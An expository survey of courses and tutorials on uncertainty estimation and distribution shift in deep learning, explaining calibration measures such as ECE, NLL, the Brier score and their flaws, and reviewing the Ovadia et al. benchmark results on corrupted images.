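# Tutorials and courses on uncertainty and distribution shift in deep learning

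## The tutorials and courses, and the concepts they start from

A neural network that classifies images assigns a probability to each possible class and picks the most probable one as its label. Users would like to use those probabilities to judge when to trust the label. Uncertainty estimation is the branch of machine learning that works on this problem. Its persistent difficulty is distribution shift. When the images in use differ from the training images, the network makes more mistakes, but the probability it gives its chosen label often stays high. Researchers teach the subject in conference tutorials, summer schools and university courses, and most of the material starts from the same few definitions.

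### The NeurIPS tutorial and its sister lectures

Tran, Lakshminarayanan and Snoek (2020) gave the best-known of these tutorials and courses, *Practical Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Robustness in Deep Learning*, at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. It ran for two and a half hours on 7 December 2020, with a 50-minute question session two days later. All three were research scientists at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups. Balaji Lakshminarayanan had helped develop deep ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks. Dustin Tran had worked on software for probabilistic models, and Jasper Snoek on Bayesian methods.

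The first part covers motivation and vocabulary. Tran and colleagues define uncertainty and robustness, show that accuracy and the quality of uncertainty estimates both fall as image corruption gets worse, and describe uses in eye-disease screening, self-driving cars, genomics and dialogue systems. They then introduce the sources of uncertainty and ways to measure it. The second part, on foundations, moves from ordinary training to networks with a probability distribution over their weights, then to ensembles, and finally to baselines that need little new code. The third part, on recent advances, deals with scale. Its recurring chart plots the quality of uncertainty and robustness against the number of parameters, from a hundred thousand to ten trillion. The presenters suggest improving on this at a given size by averaging over more predictions or building better assumptions into the model.

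On the closing slide the presenters thank Yeming Wen, Mike Dusenberry, Marton Havasi and Jeremiah Liu, each first author on one of the methods in the third part. Much of the recent work they cover therefore comes from their own circle, so their ranking of methods is worth checking against experiments by other groups. They also announced Uncertainty Baselines in the session, a code library with seven ready experimental settings and fourteen methods, which makes some of that checking easier.

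The same three people gave a shorter version at a Berkeley Lab school, which the announcement *Deep Learning for Science School* (2020) describes as a series of Thursday webinars for domain scientists from July to September 2020. The abstract of that lecture, *Uncertainty and Out-of-Distribution Robustness in Deep Learning* by Lakshminarayanan, Tran and Snoek, covers the same two key tasks, calibration and generalisation to new data, and the same families of averaging methods. The NeurIPS abstract by Tran and colleagues also covers scale and data augmentation, which is training on altered copies of the data.

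A year later, Tran and Nado gave a second related lecture, *Reliable Deep Learning with Edward2 & Uncertainty Baselines*, at the Gaussian Process Summer School. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and the University of Sheffield's *Gaussian Process Summer School 2021* (2021) page describes an online event, held from 13 to 16 September, for researchers who want to use such models. Tran and Nado refer their audience to the NeurIPS tutorial for the concepts and spend most of their slides explaining how to use software to write a network with random weights, load the shifted test sets, and keep an experiment reproducible.

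### The other courses

Yarin Gal's lectures at the 2019 Machine Learning Summer School predate the NeurIPS tutorial. Johnson (2020) lists them as three online videos in *Bayesian Deep Learning*, and the school was held in Moscow, according to the code for the practical session, *mlss2019-bayesian-deep-learning* (2019). Gal's Oxford course covers the subject at greater length. According to its synopsis, the University of Oxford's *Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2025), the course introduces the sources of error and uncertainty, then uses betting games to derive the laws of probability from the wagers a rational person would accept, before building up to neural networks.

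Andrew Gordon Wilson gave the tutorial *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Model Construction* in 2020 at ICML, a large machine learning conference. He argues for Bayesian methods in the abstract because the data leave a neural network's weights underdetermined. Many different settings of the weights then perform well, which is when averaging over them should help most. *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks*, by Jospin, Laga and colleagues, is a tutorial paper for people who know deep learning but lack a background in Bayesian statistics. Six presenters taught a morning tutorial at ECCV, a computer vision conference, on 30 September 2024 (ECCV, 2024), where Bursuc (2024) gave the opening lecture in *A Bayesian Odyssey in Uncertainty*.

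Three other courses cover a wider range of topics. The University of Jena's *Uncertainty in Deep Learning* covers calibration in its own chapter before introducing any Bayesian methods. The MIT course 6.S986, *Uncertainty Quantification with AI* (2026), begins with six lectures by the instructor, followed by a seminar in which every student presents a recent paper. DTU's *Ph. D. school on uncertainty in machine learning* (2026) offered doctoral students a week of lectures and a team programming challenge in Svendborg, Denmark.

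| Course | Date | Teacher | Audience | Syllabus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Learning Summer School, Moscow | 26 August – 5 September 2019 (whole school) | Yarin Gal | Summer-school participants | Bayesian deep learning, with a coding practical |
| ICML tutorial | 2020 | Andrew Gordon Wilson | Conference participants | Bayesian model averaging; distributions over functions; practical methods; generalisation |
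| Tutorial paper by Jospin and colleagues | Self-study | Five authors at three Australian universities | Deep learning practitioners | How to design, train, use and evaluate a Bayesian neural network |
| ECCV tutorial | 30 September 2024 | Franchi, Lafage, Laurent, Immer, Izmailov, Bursuc | Computer vision researchers | Sources of uncertainty; Bayesian networks and cheaper versions; converting a trained network; evaluation |
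| University of Oxford course | Autumn 2025 | Yarin Gal | Undergraduates and master's students | Bayesian probability; approximate inference; classification; active learning, astronomy, driving |
| University of Jena course | Winter term | University staff | Master's students in computer science | Calibration; Bayesian methods and ensembles; active learning; conformal prediction; language models |
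| MIT 6.S986, *Uncertainty Quantification with AI* | Spring 2026 | Stephen Bates | Graduate students in related areas | Calibration, distributional prediction and conformal prediction for language models and agents |
| Danish PhD school, DTU | 10–14 August 2026 | Seven lecturers | PhD students | Calibration under shift; conformal prediction; medical imaging; Bayesian deep learning; uncertain labels |

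The syllabuses have changed over these years. Conformal prediction, which turns a model's output into a set of answers that contains the true one at a chosen rate, is missing from the NeurIPS slides and the Oxford synopsis, but Jena, MIT and the Danish school all teach it. Language models have entered the syllabuses in the same way. Distribution shift gets less space than the NeurIPS title might suggest. It has no separate chapter at Jena, and at Oxford it appears by name only in the last of fifteen topics, on autonomous driving. In the Danish programme, on DTU's *Summer school challenge* page, it comes at the start, in Lisa Koch's introduction to calibration.

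The three conference tutorials were single events. Oxford taught its course in the academic year 2025–26, MIT in spring 2026, and Jena offers its module in the winter term. Two of the schools that hosted the sister lectures also continue. NERSC's *Deep Learning for Science School* (2025) page announces that the Berkeley school is restarting after a gap, with language and diffusion models now on the programme. *Registrations still open for the Gaussian Process and Uncertainty Quantification Summer School* (Álvarez, 2026) advertises the Manchester school for 14–16 September 2026, and the school's name now includes uncertainty quantification. New schools have also appeared, such as ICTP's *Advanced School on Uncertainty and Robustness of Deep Learning (DL) Models* (2026) in Trieste, which offered thirty early-career researchers nine days in July with no registration fee.

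Much of this material is free online for anyone studying alone. The NeurIPS slides are online, and Tran and Nado link to the recording. Berkeley Lab offers slides and video of the earlier lecture. The University of Oxford's *Resources* page has Gal's slide decks, demonstrations and the summer-school practical, and Jospin and colleagues put the code for their worked examples on GitHub. The current university courses are harder to follow from outside. MIT keeps its materials on the teaching platform Canvas, and a student's index of the Oxford course, *Course - Uncertainty in Deep Learning MT25*, points to Moodle, a similar platform, as well as to older notes and lecture videos. The Danish school charged for attendance, but its organisers link to the challenge code and to the slides of Søren Hauberg's lectures on Bayesian deep learning.

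### What the network outputs

Valdenegro (2021) illustrates the definitions in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning* with a network trained to tell cats from dogs, and asks what happens when someone shows it a bird.

Suppose a network is shown a photograph of a cat and gives a probability of 0.8 to "cat" and 0.2 to "dog". These probabilities form the predictive distribution, written $p(y \mid x)$, which gives the probability of each possible label $y$ for the picture $x$. The higher probability, 0.8, is the network's confidence. When the network predicts a quantity instead, such as the animal's weight, the predictive distribution has a mean and a variance, and the variance measures the uncertainty. Tran and colleagues want both confidence and variance to "quantify when we can trust the model's predictions". For the cat-and-dog network, this means at the least that about eight in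 ten predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct, a match between confidence and accuracy called calibration.

### Three ways for the data to change

Suppose the network was trained on daylight photographs from pet owners, half of cats and half of dogs. The training distribution, $p_{\text{train}}(x, y)$, describes how often each combination of picture $x$ and label $y$ occurs in photographs from this source. The test distribution, $p_{\text{test}}(x, y)$, describes the same for the pictures the network is used on. Tran and colleagues use "i.i.d." (independent and identically distributed) only when the two distributions are equal, and "out-of-distribution" whenever they differ.

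They can differ in several ways, and the joint distribution factors in two ways that help to keep these apart:

$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$$

Covariate shift is a change in $p(x)$ while $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same. For example, the owners start to send in night-time or blurred pictures. A cat at night is still a cat, so the relation from picture to label is unchanged. Covariate shift harms real networks because they learn this relation only around the pictures they were trained on. A model that had learned it perfectly for every possible picture would not be affected. The standard illustration in the NeurIPS slides is ImageNet-C, a set of test photographs with artificial corruptions of increasing strength. Tran and colleagues also list darkness, weather, road works and a move from the suburbs to the city centre as changes a self-driving car would meet. Bursuc explains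 the same examples by the gap between the domain engineers intend a system for and the domain its dataset covers, since a dataset will contain few rare poses or dangerous scenes.

Label shift is a change in $p(y)$ while $p(x \mid y)$ stays the same. Suppose a shelter where nine in ten animals are dogs starts using the network. Cats and dogs each look as they did before, but the old probabilities are now wrong. When the classes were equally common, the picture's 0.8 for "cat" meant that a cat was four times as likely as a dog to produce that picture. The shelter has one cat for every nine dogs, so the odds of "cat" are now 4 to 9. The correct probability of "cat" falls to 4/13, or about 0.31, and the best label for the same picture is now "dog".

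The bird is an example of a new class. The network must divide a total probability of 1 between "cat" and "dog", so any label it gives is wrong, and it may give that label with high confidence. Researchers also call this the open-set problem. Tran and colleagues illustrate it with a program that sorts genetic sequences, where high accuracy on the known classes doesn't prevent errors on sequences from outside them. For images, they describe training a classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes such as ships and frogs, then testing whether its confidence drops on photographs of house numbers from another collection, SVHN. Tran and Nado ask for a model that can answer "none-of-the-above".

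Tran and colleagues give these three as examples, and Bursuc lists the same three. Both lists omit the case in which $p(y \mid x)$ itself changes because people begin to apply the labels differently. The term "out-of-distribution" is also ambiguous. Tran and colleagues use it for any difference between the two distributions, while Bursuc uses it on a single slide first as a heading for all kinds of shift and then for new classes alone. The distinction matters because a network should still answer "cat" for a blurred cat, with somewhat less confidence if the blur is heavy, but should give no answer for a bird, which belongs to a new class. It is therefore safer to call the general phenomenon distribution shift, and to say whether an out-of-distribution picture is an altered version of a known class or a member of a new one.

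### Data uncertainty and model uncertainty

Nearly all the courses divide uncertainty in two by asking whether more data would remove it.

Data uncertainty, or aleatoric uncertainty, comes from noise and ambiguity in the examples. A small grey shape on a sofa may be a cat or a dog, and two people who label the picture may disagree. More photographs of the same quality would only show more precisely that such shapes are cats about half the time. Tran and colleagues list human disagreement, imprecise instruments and missing information as causes. Bursuc adds cases from vision: a pedestrian and a person on a scooter look alike from far away, and radiologists outline the same lung nodule differently. Both qualify the usual statement that data uncertainty is irreducible, since another camera angle or a better sensor can reduce it by changing the network's input.

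Model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, comes from not knowing which model is right. Many settings of a network's weights can fit the same training pictures. If the cats in those pictures mostly sat indoors, one version of the network may tell cats from dogs by the shape of the ears and another by the furniture. The two versions agree on the training pictures but disagree on a cat in a field. Training on a few hundred photographs of outdoor cats would rule out the version that relies on furniture. Tran and colleagues therefore call this uncertainty reducible, and state that it vanishes in the limit of infinite data, provided the data can identify the model.

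Bursuc treats distribution shift and scarce data as causes of model uncertainty, which he prefers to call "knowledge uncertainty", and DTU also counts unfamiliar inputs among the model's limitations. A student's notes on the first Oxford lecture of autumn 2025, *Lecture - Uncertainty in Deep Learning MT25, Introduction*, put shift under "data uncertainty" but then classify it as epistemic, which shows how easily the two sets of terms get mixed up. Treating shift as a source of model uncertainty is reasonable, because models that gave the same predictions in training can give different ones on unfamiliar pictures.

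But the match is only approximate, because more data can help only if it comes from the new distribution. More pictures of cats and dogs will not teach the network about birds, and at the dog shelter all the well-trained models would agree on the wrong answer. The same can happen with the cat in the field if every model that fits the training set relies on the furniture. Jospin and colleagues write that inputs from outside the training distribution "will have high epistemic uncertainty" in a Bayesian network. This is a prediction that experiments have to test, because the definition of epistemic uncertainty does not guarantee it.

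Some teachers doubt that anyone can separate the two kinds of uncertainty cleanly in practice. Bursuc calls them idealised and warns that real data mix them. Christian Baumgartner goes further in his abstract for the DTU school in Denmark. He writes that recent benchmarks in classification and segmentation show the two components to be strongly entangled, and that the measure recommended by theory is often not the one that performs best. He also writes that the division breaks down altogether for language-model agents that interact with a user. Such an agent can ask questions, which makes it unclear which part of its uncertainty is irreducible. He still devoted his second lecture to clinical uses of uncertainty, so he does not regard the estimates as worthless.

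### One setting of the weights

These definitions lead to the premise that the Bayesian and ensemble parts of the courses share. Ordinary training searches for a single setting of the weights, $\theta^*$, that makes the training labels most probable:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \Big[-\sum_{(x,y)} \log p(y \mid x, \theta) - \log p(\theta)\Big]$$

The first term is a penalty that grows when the network gives a low probability to the correct label of a training picture. The second penalizes weights that seemed implausible before training, and in common practice it keeps the weights small. The search ends with one network, which gives one predictive distribution for each picture. Jospin and colleagues point out that the procedure discards every other possible setting of the weights. If it keeps the ear-based network, it discards the furniture-based one, so the prediction no longer reflects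 their disagreement over the cat in the field.

Tran and colleagues conclude that such a network expresses data uncertainty but no model uncertainty. The 0.8 and 0.2 can reflect ambiguity in pictures of this kind, but not what an equally good network would have predicted. The two broad ways to account for such alternative networks are to estimate a distribution over weights or to train several networks and average them. Wilson's abstract describes the first as "marginalization instead of optimization", where marginalization means averaging over the possible weights in proportion to their probability.

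The premise is hard to dispute as a matter of definition, since a single setting has no spread. But a single network's confidence may still be useful on unfamiliar pictures. An ordinary classifier trained on CIFAR-10 may well be less sure of house numbers than of ships and frogs, and Tran and colleagues leave this to be measured by the test they propose. The size of the drop in confidence, and whether it occurs on the pictures the network gets wrong, depend on the network and the kind of shift.

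## Measuring whether a model's confidence can be trusted

Tran and colleagues introduce the measures of confidence with a weather forecast. Take all the days on which a model gave rain a probability of 80%. If it rained on fewer than 80% of them, the model is overconfident, and if it rained on more, underconfident. The calibration error is the gap between the forecast and the observed frequency:

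$$\text{calibration error} = |\text{confidence} - \text{accuracy}|$$

Nobody can check this on a single day, because it either rains or it doesn't. Calibration belongs to a group of predictions, and it depends on where the group comes from. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define a perfectly calibrated classifier by

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

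where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted label, $Y$ the correct one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. The probability on the left is over the distribution of pictures and labels. The same network can therefore be calibrated on daylight photographs and overconfident on night-time ones, with no change to its weights.

### From the reliability diagram to one number

A network rarely gives the same confidence twice, so researchers sort its predictions into bins by confidence, for example ten bins each 0.1 wide. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its confidence. A calibrated model follows the diagonal, and an overconfident one falls below it.

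Tran and colleagues take their diagram from Guo and colleagues, who compared two networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. LeNet, an old five-layer network, stayed close to the diagonal. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. That comparison dates from 2017, and *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) cites later work in which newer designs were among the best calibrated.

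The diagram doesn't show how many predictions each bin holds. Expected calibration error (ECE) takes this into account by weighting each bin's gap by its share of the $N$ predictions:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$, and $\text{acc}(b)$ and $\text{conf}(b)$ are their accuracy and average confidence.

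Suppose a model makes 100 predictions, 60 with a confidence of 0.9 and 40 with a confidence of 0.6. It gets 85% of the first group right and 55% of the second:

$$\text{ECE} = 0.6 \times |0.85 - 0.90| + 0.4 \times |0.55 - 0.60| = 0.05$$

Then the data shift. The confidences stay as they were, but accuracy falls to 60% and 40%:

$$\text{ECE} = 0.6 \times |0.60 - 0.90| + 0.4 \times |0.40 - 0.60| = 0.26$$

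Average confidence is 0.78 both times, while overall accuracy drops from 73% to 52%, so someone who sees only the confidences would not notice the change. The drop in accuracy would not have raised the ECE if confidence had fallen with it. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also describe the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which rises here from 0.05 to 0.30.

### Calibrated but useless

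Tran and colleagues point out on their slides that a model can have a perfect ECE without distinguishing positive cases from negative ones. If three of ten patients are ill and a model predicts a 0.3 probability of illness for each of the ten, it is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a doctor find the three who are ill.

Compare it with a model that does sort the patients. Of 100 patients, 30 of them ill, it gives 60 a probability of 0.1, and 6 of those are ill. It gives the other 40 a probability of 0.6, and 24 of those are ill. Its ECE is also zero, so ECE can't distinguish the useful model from the useless one. The tutorial turns next to two scores that can, the negative log-likelihood (NLL) and the Brier score:

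$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(y_n \mid x_n)$$

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(p(k \mid x_n) - \mathbf{1}[y_n = k]\big)^2$$

NLL depends only on the probability given to the correct label $y_n$. The Brier score compares the probability of each of the $K$ classes with $\mathbf{1}[y_n = k]$, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Some authors leave out the division by $K$, which doubles the score when there are two classes. Lower is better for both NLL and the Brier score. The constant forecast of 0.3 has a Brier score of 0.21 and an NLL of 0.61, compared with 0.15 and 0.46 for the model that sorts the patients.

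Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. If an event has a true probability $q$ and the forecaster reports $p$, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when $p = q$. The expected NLL, $-q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$, also has its minimum at $p = q$.

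ECE gives a forecaster no incentive to report the true probabilities. A forecaster who knows that they are 0.1 and 0.6 gains nothing by reporting them instead of 0.3 for everyone. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) add that ECE is not the calibration part of any proper scoring rule, but they report it because it is popular and intuitive.

### Taking the Brier score apart

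The Brier score does have a calibration part. For a yes-or-no event, with predictions grouped by their value, it splits into three terms:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}_{\text{uncertainty}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\bar{y}_b - \bar{y})^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(p_b - \bar{y}_b)^2}_{\text{reliability}}$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is how often the event happens overall, $\bar{y}_b$ is how often it happens in group $b$, and $p_b$ is the probability the model gave that group. Uncertainty is the score of a model that always predicts the overall frequency. Resolution is the improvement from separating likely cases from unlikely ones. Reliability is the squared gap between forecast and frequency, so lower is better. The two medical models both have an uncertainty of 0.21 and a reliability of zero, but resolution is zero for the constant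 forecast and 0.06 for the other.

The same calculation works for the shifted data if the event is "the chosen label is right":

| Measure | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Average confidence | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| ECE | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| NLL | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| Brier score | 0.178 | 0.310 |
| – uncertainty | 0.197 | 0.250 |
| – resolution (subtracted) | 0.022 | 0.010 |
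| – reliability | 0.003 | 0.070 |

About half of the rise in the Brier score comes from worse calibration. Most of the rest comes from the uncertainty term, because a label that is right 52% of the time is close to a coin toss. The confidences also separate right answers from wrong ones less well than before.

This breakdown works well here because the example has only two confidence values. Lane points out that when every prediction has a different value, each forms its own group and the reliability term equals the whole score. To use the breakdown on a modern network, researchers must first bin similar predictions, as they do for ECE.

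Tran and colleagues warn that NLL can overemphasise very small probabilities. A prediction that gives the correct label a probability of 0.0001 adds 9.2 to the total NLL, as much as 87 predictions that give it 0.9. A few wrongly labelled test pictures can therefore distort the result. The Brier score is bounded, but Ovadia and colleagues note that it is insensitive to the probabilities of rare events. Forecasts of 0.001 and 0.01 score almost the same, although the second implies ten times the risk.

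Neither score measures calibration alone, since a more accurate model can have a better score and worse calibration. Training on a proper scoring rule doesn't guarantee calibration either. Most classifiers are trained to minimise NLL, yet many are overconfident. Guo and colleagues explain that once a network labels nearly all its training images correctly, it can lower the training NLL further by becoming more confident. In one of their CIFAR-100 runs, the network overfitted this way, and its test NLL got worse while its test error fell from 29% to 27%. The true probabilities get the best average score over the whole distribution, but not necessarily on the training images, which are only a sample from it.

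All these measures require the correct label to be one of the known classes. A bird shown to the cat-and-dog network has no such label, so inputs from new classes need other tests.

### The faults of ECE

*Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) is the most detailed criticism of ECE. Dustin Tran, a presenter of the NeurIPS tutorial, co-wrote the paper. It appeared more than a year before the tutorial, but the slides include none of its objections.

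One objection is that errors can cancel within a bin. Nixon and colleagues give an example in which a model makes 450 predictions with a confidence of 0.52, all wrong, and 550 with a confidence of 0.58, all right. With ten bins, all the predictions fall in the bin from 0.5 to 0.6. The average confidence is 0.553 and the accuracy is 0.55, so the ECE is 0.003. With twenty bins, the two groups fall into separate bins and the ECE rises to 0.465. Real networks are rarely this extreme, but their confidences do cluster near 1, so one or two bins often determine most of the result.

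ECE also covers only the top-ranked class. A doctor may need to know whether the second most likely disease has a probability of 5% or 30%, and a model can have an ECE of zero while getting this wrong. Pooling the classes also hides errors, because overconfidence about one class can offset underconfidence about another. Nixon and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, using histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy observed in its bin on separate data. This correction cut ordinary ECE by 78%, from 0.067 to 0.015, but cut the error calculated separately for each class by only 19%, from 0.224 to 0.181.

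When the test set is small, ECE can also show an error for a perfectly calibrated model. Suppose such a model makes ten predictions with a confidence of 0.8. Exactly eight will be right only about 30% of the time. Otherwise, accuracy will differ from confidence by chance, and because ECE uses absolute values, the gaps in different bins add up instead of cancelling. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated model a million times, with confidences like those of a real CIFAR-10 network. With 200 predictions and the usual 15 bins, ECE consistently showed a large error, although the true error was zero.

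Because of this bias, a perfectly calibrated model making the same 100 predictions as in the worked example would have an ECE of about 0.04 on average, by chance alone. The 0.05 before the shift is therefore weak evidence of miscalibration, while the 0.26 after it is far too large to be chance. The bias also depends on sample size, so ECE values from test sets of different sizes are not directly comparable. Averaging within bins lowers the estimate by hiding real errors, so with a limited sample the ECE can be too high or too low.

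These faults can change which method looks best. Nixon and colleagues used 32 versions of calibration error to rank eight ways of correcting a CIFAR-10 network's confidence. Temperature scaling, which divides the network's outputs by one fitted number, ranked first by ECE. Histogram binning with separate bins for each class ranked sixth by ECE but first by both of the main alternatives the paper proposes. This disagreement doesn't prove that the ECE ranking is wrong, because the versions measure somewhat different things and nobody knows the true calibration error of a real network.

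Roelofs and colleagues estimated the true calibration error from smooth curves fitted to the outputs of ten networks. The best correction according to standard ECE matched the best according to this estimate for three of the ten networks, while the best according to their own measure matched it for seven. The comparison is informative but not final, because the true error was itself estimated and they used a squared version of it.

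### The proposed replacements

The two alternatives from Nixon and colleagues deal with the class and bin problems. Static calibration error (SCE) covers all $K$ class probabilities. It applies the ECE formula to each class in turn, with separate bins, comparing the probability given to that class with how often it is the correct label. SCE is the average of the results:

$$\text{SCE} = \frac{\text{ECE}_1 + \text{ECE}_2 + \dots + \text{ECE}_K}{K}$$

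Adaptive calibration error (ACE) does the same but sets the bin edges so that each bin holds the same number of predictions. When Nixon and colleagues varied the number of bins, equal-count bins ranked methods more consistently than equal-width bins, with an average rank correlation of 0.59 against 0.37. Equal-count bins also did better in simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, where the true error is known. ACE works less well in tasks with many classes, because most class probabilities are close to zero and dominate the average. A thresholded version leaves out probabilities below a cutoff such as 0.01.

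Other proposals correct the estimate. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) describes how to subtract the approximate small-sample bias. Roelofs and colleagues put equal numbers of predictions in each bin and add bins as long as accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. This assumes that more confident predictions are more often right. They defend this assumption only for test data from the training distribution, so the method needs separate checking on shifted data. A third approach replaces the bins with a smooth curve, but *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) notes that researchers then have to choose the amount of smoothing instead of the number of bins.

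Lane counts 82 measures, with about ten new ones each year since 2017. *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)* (2026) proposes one for labels that are themselves probabilities, as when half the annotators label an image "cat" and the other half label it "dog". The names also cause confusion, because a widely used implementation of SCE calculates something different from the published definition, according to *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022).

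Newer teaching material seems to add alternatives to ECE without replacing it, though the two examples here can't establish what university courses teach. Franchi, Lafage and colleagues (2025) taught *Torch-Uncertainty Overview* as a tutorial at the French conference PFIA in July 2025. Their lecture gives ECE as the measure of calibration and warns that the result is sensitive to bin sizes. ACE appears only in the software demonstration, in a list with ECE, NLL and the Brier score. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025), a written introduction for learners, explains the problems with bins before presenting ACE, its thresholded version and two measures without bins. Two recent research papers show a similar mix. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) includes SCE and ACE among its measures, while *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable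 Labels* (2026) still estimates ECE with bins and warns about both sampling error and errors hidden within a bin.

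## The benchmark behind the lesson that calibration degrades under shift

Tran and colleagues make their central point in two slides about the corrupted photographs of ImageNet-C. The first shows that accuracy falls as the corruption gets stronger. On the second, they say that the quality of the uncertainty estimates falls too, which leads to "overconfident mistakes". A year later, Tran and Nado gave the same two findings as the reason for their research on reliable deep learning.

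The slides' evidence that calibration degrades under shift comes from the benchmark by Ovadia and colleagues, which two of the tutorial's presenters, Snoek and Lakshminarayanan, co-wrote. That evidence is about expected calibration error (ECE), which also rises when confidence falls but accuracy falls faster. It therefore doesn't imply that confidence stays constant while accuracy drops, as a listener could assume.

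### How the benchmark works

Ovadia and colleagues trained every model on ordinary data and tuned it on ordinary held-out data. They then tested it on data they had altered, so no method could prepare for the shift. They compared seven methods:

- a plain network, which they call "vanilla", with its confidence left as it is
- the same network after temperature scaling on clean held-out data
- a deep ensemble of ten networks
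- dropout, which switches off random units during prediction and averages many such predictions
- stochastic variational inference (SVI), which learns a mean and a spread for each weight in place of a single value
- last-layer dropout and last-layer SVI, two cheaper versions that keep the randomness to the end of the network.

| Data | Task | Network | Change to the test data | Inputs from new classes |
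|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, 10 classes | LeNet | Rotation or sideways movement, in growing amounts | Not-MNIST, a set of letters |
| CIFAR-10 | Small pictures, 10 classes | 20-layer ResNet | 80 corruptions | SVHN house numbers |
| ImageNet | Photographs, 1,000 classes | 50-layer ResNet | 80 corruptions | None |
| 20 Newsgroups | Posts from 10 of the 20 groups | LSTM, a network that reads text in sequence | None | Posts from the other 10 groups; unrelated sentences |
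| Criteo | Whether a user clicks an advertisement, 37 million examples | Three hidden layers | Random replacement of category values | None |

The 80 corruptions are 16 types at five strengths each, from the set that Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019. Gaussian blur, for example, is slight at strength 1 and removes most of the detail at strength 5. The label stays the same throughout.

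The newsgroup test differs because the posts that Ovadia and colleagues call "shifted" come from the other ten groups, which are new classes. The experiment can therefore show whether the model becomes less confident on them, but it can't measure the model's calibration.

### Accuracy and ECE on corrupted images

Ovadia and colleagues found that accuracy fell and ECE rose as corruption got stronger on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for every method they tested. The methods had similarly low ECE under weak corruption, but the ensembles were the most accurate and best calibrated under strong corruption.

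The paper shows results for each of the five corruption strengths only in plots. Its appendix tables pool all the corrupted test sets and report quartiles for ECE and the proper scoring rules, but not for accuracy. In the table below, a quarter of the corrupted sets had an ECE below the lower quartile, and a quarter had an ECE above the upper quartile.

| ECE | CIFAR-10, lower quartile | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, lower quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
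|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |
| Dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| SVI | 0.029 | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – | – |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.069 | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.034 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
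| Last-layer SVI | 0.058 | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.065 | 0.106 | 0.148 |

For the plain CIFAR-10 network, confidence and accuracy were at least 29 percentage points apart on a quarter of the corrupted sets. Temperature scaling reduced the median gap by more than half, but the gap was still at least 18 percentage points on a quarter of the sets.

Ovadia and colleagues conclude that methods that account for model uncertainty do significantly better than temperature scaling as the shift grows. Their table clearly supports this for ensembles, but the evidence for the other methods is weaker. On CIFAR-10, dropout's upper quartile is almost the same as temperature scaling's, and SVI's is slightly higher. But the upper quartile is only a rough guide to the strongest corruptions, because some types do far more damage than others at the same strength.

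The Brier score also changes the picture for dropout. On ImageNet, dropout had less than half the median ECE of the plain network, but its median Brier score was worse, at 0.754 against 0.733. Temperature scaling scored 0.726 and the ensemble 0.667. Dropout therefore matched its confidence to its accuracy better while giving worse predictions overall. (These scores leave out the division by $K$.)

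The results for the last-layer methods are also more mixed than the paper's summary, in which Ovadia and colleagues write that both did worse than the plain network on shifted images. On CIFAR-10, their median ECE was a little higher. On ImageNet, however, last-layer dropout had a lower ECE and Brier score than the plain network at all three quartiles, while last-layer SVI had a worse Brier score at all three. It is safer to conclude that randomness in the last layer alone brought little reliable benefit.

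An ensemble of ten networks also has ten times as many weights as one network, which might explain its advantage. To check, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in the plain and dropout networks for CIFAR-10. The wider networks were no more accurate and no better calibrated under medium or strong corruption. This is good evidence against size as the explanation, although the wider networks were still much smaller than the ensemble, because doubling the filters gives most layers only about four times as many weights.

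### Where the ranking changed

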